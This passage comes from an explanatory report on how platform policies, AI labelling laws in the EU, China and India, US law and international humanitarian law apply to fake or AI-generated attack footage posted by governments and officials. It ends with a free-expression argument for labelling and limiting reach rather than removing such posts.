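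Community Notes are an exception, because volunteers can attach them to any account. In June 2025 volunteers used them to correct both the Tehran Times and the Israeli military. X's payment rule doesn't deter ministries, which don't depend on advertising money from X. Trump posted the Kharg videos on Truth Social, which he founded, so a moderator there would have had to overrule him.

Governments and platforms have been much harsher on state media, for reasons that did not require proving a particular video false. The European Union banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states in March 2022, as part of its sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Meta banned RT from its platforms in 2024, accusing it of covert influence operations.

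### Laws that require labels

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic (quoted in Zolynski 2026, *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*). A fake of a burning city therefore counts even if no recognizable person appears in it.

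William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* lists the conditions that the EU's guidelines take from this definition. The content must noticeably resemble a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or could plausibly exist, and the audience the maker could expect must be liable to take it for real. Obvious fantasy doesn't qualify, so the Iranian video of a Statue of Liberty with the head of Baal probably isn't a deep fake. The law firm Covington noted that, under a draft of the guidelines, it doesn't matter whether the maker meant to deceive anyone.

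Article 50(4) of the Act requires the "deployer" of the AI system, meaning whoever uses it under their own authority, to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not postpone it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the package only gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

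The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content. An AI version of the Paris film with a disclosure only in its closing title would break this rule.

The Act also names public authorities among the possible deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the duty to deployers outside the EU who intend their content to reach people there, and give posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as an example. On this reading, a foreign ministry outside the EU that generates fake footage of an air raid and posts it publicly online has to label it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

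Governments have several ways around the duty.

- The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could argue that a video meant to frighten an enemy qualifies. The argument is weaker for a video addressed to the public, because its purpose is partly political.
- Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Sky's *The Wargame* would probably fall under this lighter duty.
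- A person who reposts somebody else's clip is not a deployer. Nor is an organization that commissions an advertising agency and leaves it to decide whether and how to use AI.
- The definition covers only AI. An explosion that an artist adds with ordinary effects software needs no label.

The exemption for reposting matters most because state outlets and officials often publish clips that others made. If the Tehran Times simply copied its "doomsday" video from TikTok, the duty would fall on the hobbyist who made it.

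The rules are also hard to enforce against governments. Each EU country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, and international law generally protects states from other countries' regulators when those states act as governments.

Platforms that only host a deep fake aren't deployers either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the deep fake's markings. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to public debate, and its list of possible measures includes prominent marking of deep fakes.

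#### China and India

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI-made content must be visibly labelled as such, and on a video the label must appear at the start and near the player. The file's metadata must also contain a hidden label identifying the service that made the content. Users who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

Unlike the EU's labelling duty, the Chinese rules also apply to platforms. A platform must check each file for the hidden label and, if it finds one, mark the post as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user has declared the use of AI, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. This system can catch a clip that a state outlet has reposted, because platforms check files on upload, regardless of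 who made them. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the rules, answers to the same leadership as the country's state media, so it is unlikely to embarrass them over a video that suits the government.

India's internet rules, amended in February 2026, now cover AI-made or altered audio and video that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. Services that generate such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers.

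The same amendment gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful content after a court or government order. That is fast enough to limit the spread of fake air-raid footage, but it leaves platforms almost no time to check whether the footage is real. The government can use this power against false footage of an attack, but anyone who wants to challenge a video from the government itself has no comparable power.

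### Why US law does little to stop a president

The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects people from the government but doesn't limit what the government says, as the Supreme Court held in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* in 2009. A citizen frightened by the Kharg videos therefore couldn't sue on the ground that an official statement was false.

Other federal laws deal with false reports, but none fits the case well.

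- A criminal law on hoaxes covers false reports of crimes such as bombings and terrorist attacks. An American military strike on Iran is not one of the crimes on its list.
- The rule against broadcasting hoaxes about crimes or catastrophes applies to radio and television stations, not to social media.
- Congress regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorized "publicity or propaganda". Government auditors have used the ban mainly against covert, self-promoting or partisan material. Trump posted openly, and posting a video costs almost nothing.
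- The Smith-Mundt Act restricts the use of government broadcasting to influence Americans, but it covers the State Department and the agency that runs VOA, not the White House.
- Federal law also forbids knowingly false reports that could move the price of a commodity. A report that Iran's main oil terminal was exploding might qualify, but a prosecutor would have to prove that Trump knew he was making a false report. Trump could answer that it was a taunt.

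A prosecutor would also face *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. The Court added that most of a president's public communications are likely to count as official. *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) bars suing a president for damages over official acts. State laws help even less, because a state has little power over a president's official conduct, and California's AI Transparency Act, for example, puts duties on large AI companies.

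That leaves Congress, which can hold hearings, attach conditions to spending or impeach. A bipartisan House bill introduced in late 2025, the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, would require federal officials to put a disclaimer on AI-generated content they publish. Such a law would have required a label on the Kharg post, which had none. The bill has not become law, and if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and members would have to reintroduce it.

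A labelling rule for officials would avoid the usual free-speech objection to compulsory labels, because it would limit the government's speech and not a citizen's. A president's lawyers would probably argue that Congress can't dictate how the commander-in-chief addresses an enemy. Congress would have a stronger position if it forbade agencies to spend money on making or publishing unlabelled synthetic footage, because the constitution gives it control over spending. A spending ban would apply more easily to posts from the White House's official accounts than to a clip that the president finds online and reposts from a phone.

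### The law of war and of threats

#### Tricks and perfidy

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An army may publish a fake video of a tank column to make the enemy defend the wrong road.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making the enemy believe that the law of war protects somebody, intending to betray that belief. The standard example is soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) point out in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that synthetic media showing medical staff or surrendering soldiers could raise this problem. A fake video of a white flag that lured a patrol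 into an ambush would be perfidy, but a fake video of a burning city would not, because it doesn't persuade anyone that a person or place has legal protection.

The article covers deceiving an adversary. It doesn't cover a government that deceives its own citizens or foreign viewers, and no other rule in the Protocol forbids such deception in general.

A military commander who sees such footage has duties under Article 57, which requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose that commanders be at least 95 per cent confident that footage is authentic before relying on it for an attack in a populated area, and 85 per cent in an uninhabited one. These thresholds are not part of the law, but the duty to verify is, so an Iranian commander who fired at a neighbouring country because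 of the Kharg videos could not have escaped responsibility by blaming Trump's post.

#### Threats

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits violence, and threats of violence, whose main purpose is to "spread terror among the civilian population". Realistic video of a named city under attack, published by the country that would attack it, seems to fit that description. The main purpose is hard to prove, however, because a government can nearly always reply that it meant to deter the enemy's leaders and that frightened civilians were a side effect. The best-known conviction for terror, that of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, concerned the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, and there is no comparable case about a video.

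Russia, Ukraine and North Korea have ratified the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the ban on terrorizing civilians as customary law, which binds every state. The ban applies only during an armed conflict, so North Korea's animated strike on Washington would come under the United Nations Charter instead.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. In 1996 the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so a state may threaten to defend itself. If the Kharg videos were a threat, their legality therefore depends on whether bombing the island would have been lawful self-defence, and Washington and Tehran would disagree about that. The threat matters less legally because the two countries were already fighting,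 and any case would concentrate on the bombing itself.

#### Propaganda and false news

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that nearly all countries have joined, requires states to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war". The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this as propaganda for aggression and exempts appeals for self-defence. Because states must pass the laws themselves, the ban depends on governments restraining themselves. The United States joined with a reservation that it would not restrict speech protected by its constitution.

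The closest thing to a treaty against false news is a 1936 convention on broadcasting. Its members promise to prevent broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knows, or should know, are incorrect. The United States never joined, and Britain and France left in the 1980s.

In a more recent and more directly relevant text, the free-expression monitors of the UN and three regional organizations declared in 2017 that state officials should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. They added that governments should take care to publish reliable information, including on security. The declaration would cover the Evin clip, the Tehran Times video and the Kharg post, but it is a statement of principle with no legal force.

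### Four videos against the rules

The table applies each rule as if it had been in force when the video appeared and had covered the platform. In fact, only the Kharg videos appeared after X's rule and the EU's labelling duty took effect, and Trump posted them on Truth Social.

| Rule | Paris film, posted by Ukraine's parliament | "Doomsday" video, posted by the Tehran Times | Evin clip, posted by Israel's foreign minister | Kharg videos, posted by Trump |
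|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's removal for risk of imminent harm | No | No, as in the Haifa case | Unlikely for the clip alone | Arguable, because of the risk of retaliation |
| Meta's "High Risk AI" label | No, but trimmed copies could get "High Risk" | Yes | Yes, or "High Risk" if the maker didn't use AI | Yes |
| X's loss of payments | No, the film used special effects | Only if the account earned money | Only if the account earned money and AI made the clip | Only if the account earned money |
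| EU labelling duty | No, unless the makers used AI | On whoever generated it | On whoever generated it, if AI did | On the White House only if it generated the videos |
| Perfidy | No | No | No | No |
| Threats to terrorize civilians | No, the sender was not the attacker | No, it claimed a past attack | No, it claimed a past attack | Weak case, as the target was an oil terminal |
| Threat of force under the UN Charter | No | No | No | Possible, if bombing Kharg would have been unlawful |
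| Propaganda for war | No, it asked others to defend a country under attack | Depends on who was the aggressor | Depends on who was the aggressor | Depends on who was the aggressor, and the US has a reservation |

Meta's labeling rule fits the three misleading posts best, but it is a private company's rule, which staff apply by hand and seldom use. The EU's duty is hard to apply because it depends on who made each video. Investigators haven't established who made the Evin clip, and the published reports on the Kharg videos don't identify their maker.

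The table also understates the harm around the Evin clip. Posts urging people to go to the bombed prison clearly put them at risk of physical harm, and Meta's threshold for removal would cover those posts but not the picture of the gate.

### The free-expression case against removal

The Oversight Board tests Meta's decisions against Article 19 of the same Covenant, which protects free expression. A restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's safety, and be the least intrusive measure that would work. The Board holds that preventing people from being misled isn't a legitimate aim in itself. In the Haifa case, it saw no need for removal because a label would have given viewers the information they needed.

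This reasoning supports allowing mock-ups. A rule against realistic footage of attacks that never happened would have removed the Paris film, and perhaps a television drama about a Russian attack on Britain. Both are arguments about what could happen, and people are entitled to make such arguments vividly. Those who find the Paris film manipulative can say so, as many did in 2022.

Wrongly removing a genuine video also does more harm than wrongly labeling it. A platform can take the label off, but a deleted video may be lost if nobody saved a copy first. In 2017, YouTube's software for finding extremist material took down thousands of videos that activists had posted to document the war in Syria. Detectors for AI video also flag real clips, and one witness's recording may be the only evidence of an air strike.

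Governments would also have a say in what counts as fake. Venezuela's communications minister suggested that real footage of an American strike was AI-generated. A minister with the power to order removal within three hours could have ordered platforms to take it down. A country at war has a strong reason to use such a power against real footage of its own bombs hitting civilians.

Another objection to deleting official posts is that they are evidence. If a moderator had deleted the Kharg videos, the public would have found it harder to establish that the president had falsely announced an attack and to hold him responsible. A prominent label preserves the post and corrects it in the same place.

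Platforms rarely apply the labels, a weakness that several Board members pointed out in both rulings. In the Haifa case, some argued that Meta should also stop recommending labelled fakes or show them to fewer people during a war, because its labels don't reduce a post's reach. In the councillor's case, a minority thought that the harm was serious enough, and Meta's labelling rare enough, to justify removing the post even if it had contained no hate speech. Labelling some posts can also make unlabelled false posts seem more credible.

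Limiting a post's reach answers most of these objections. A platform could leave an official's fake footage on the official's own page, with a label, and stop its software from recommending it to strangers. This would preserve the record of what the official posted, as well as the official's right to speak, which doesn't include a right to an audience of millions. Limiting reach would work best in the first hours, before fact-checkers have finished, so a platform would sometimes have to limit a real video while somebody checked it. Removal would still be right for posts that send people into danger, such as those that called crowds to Evin.
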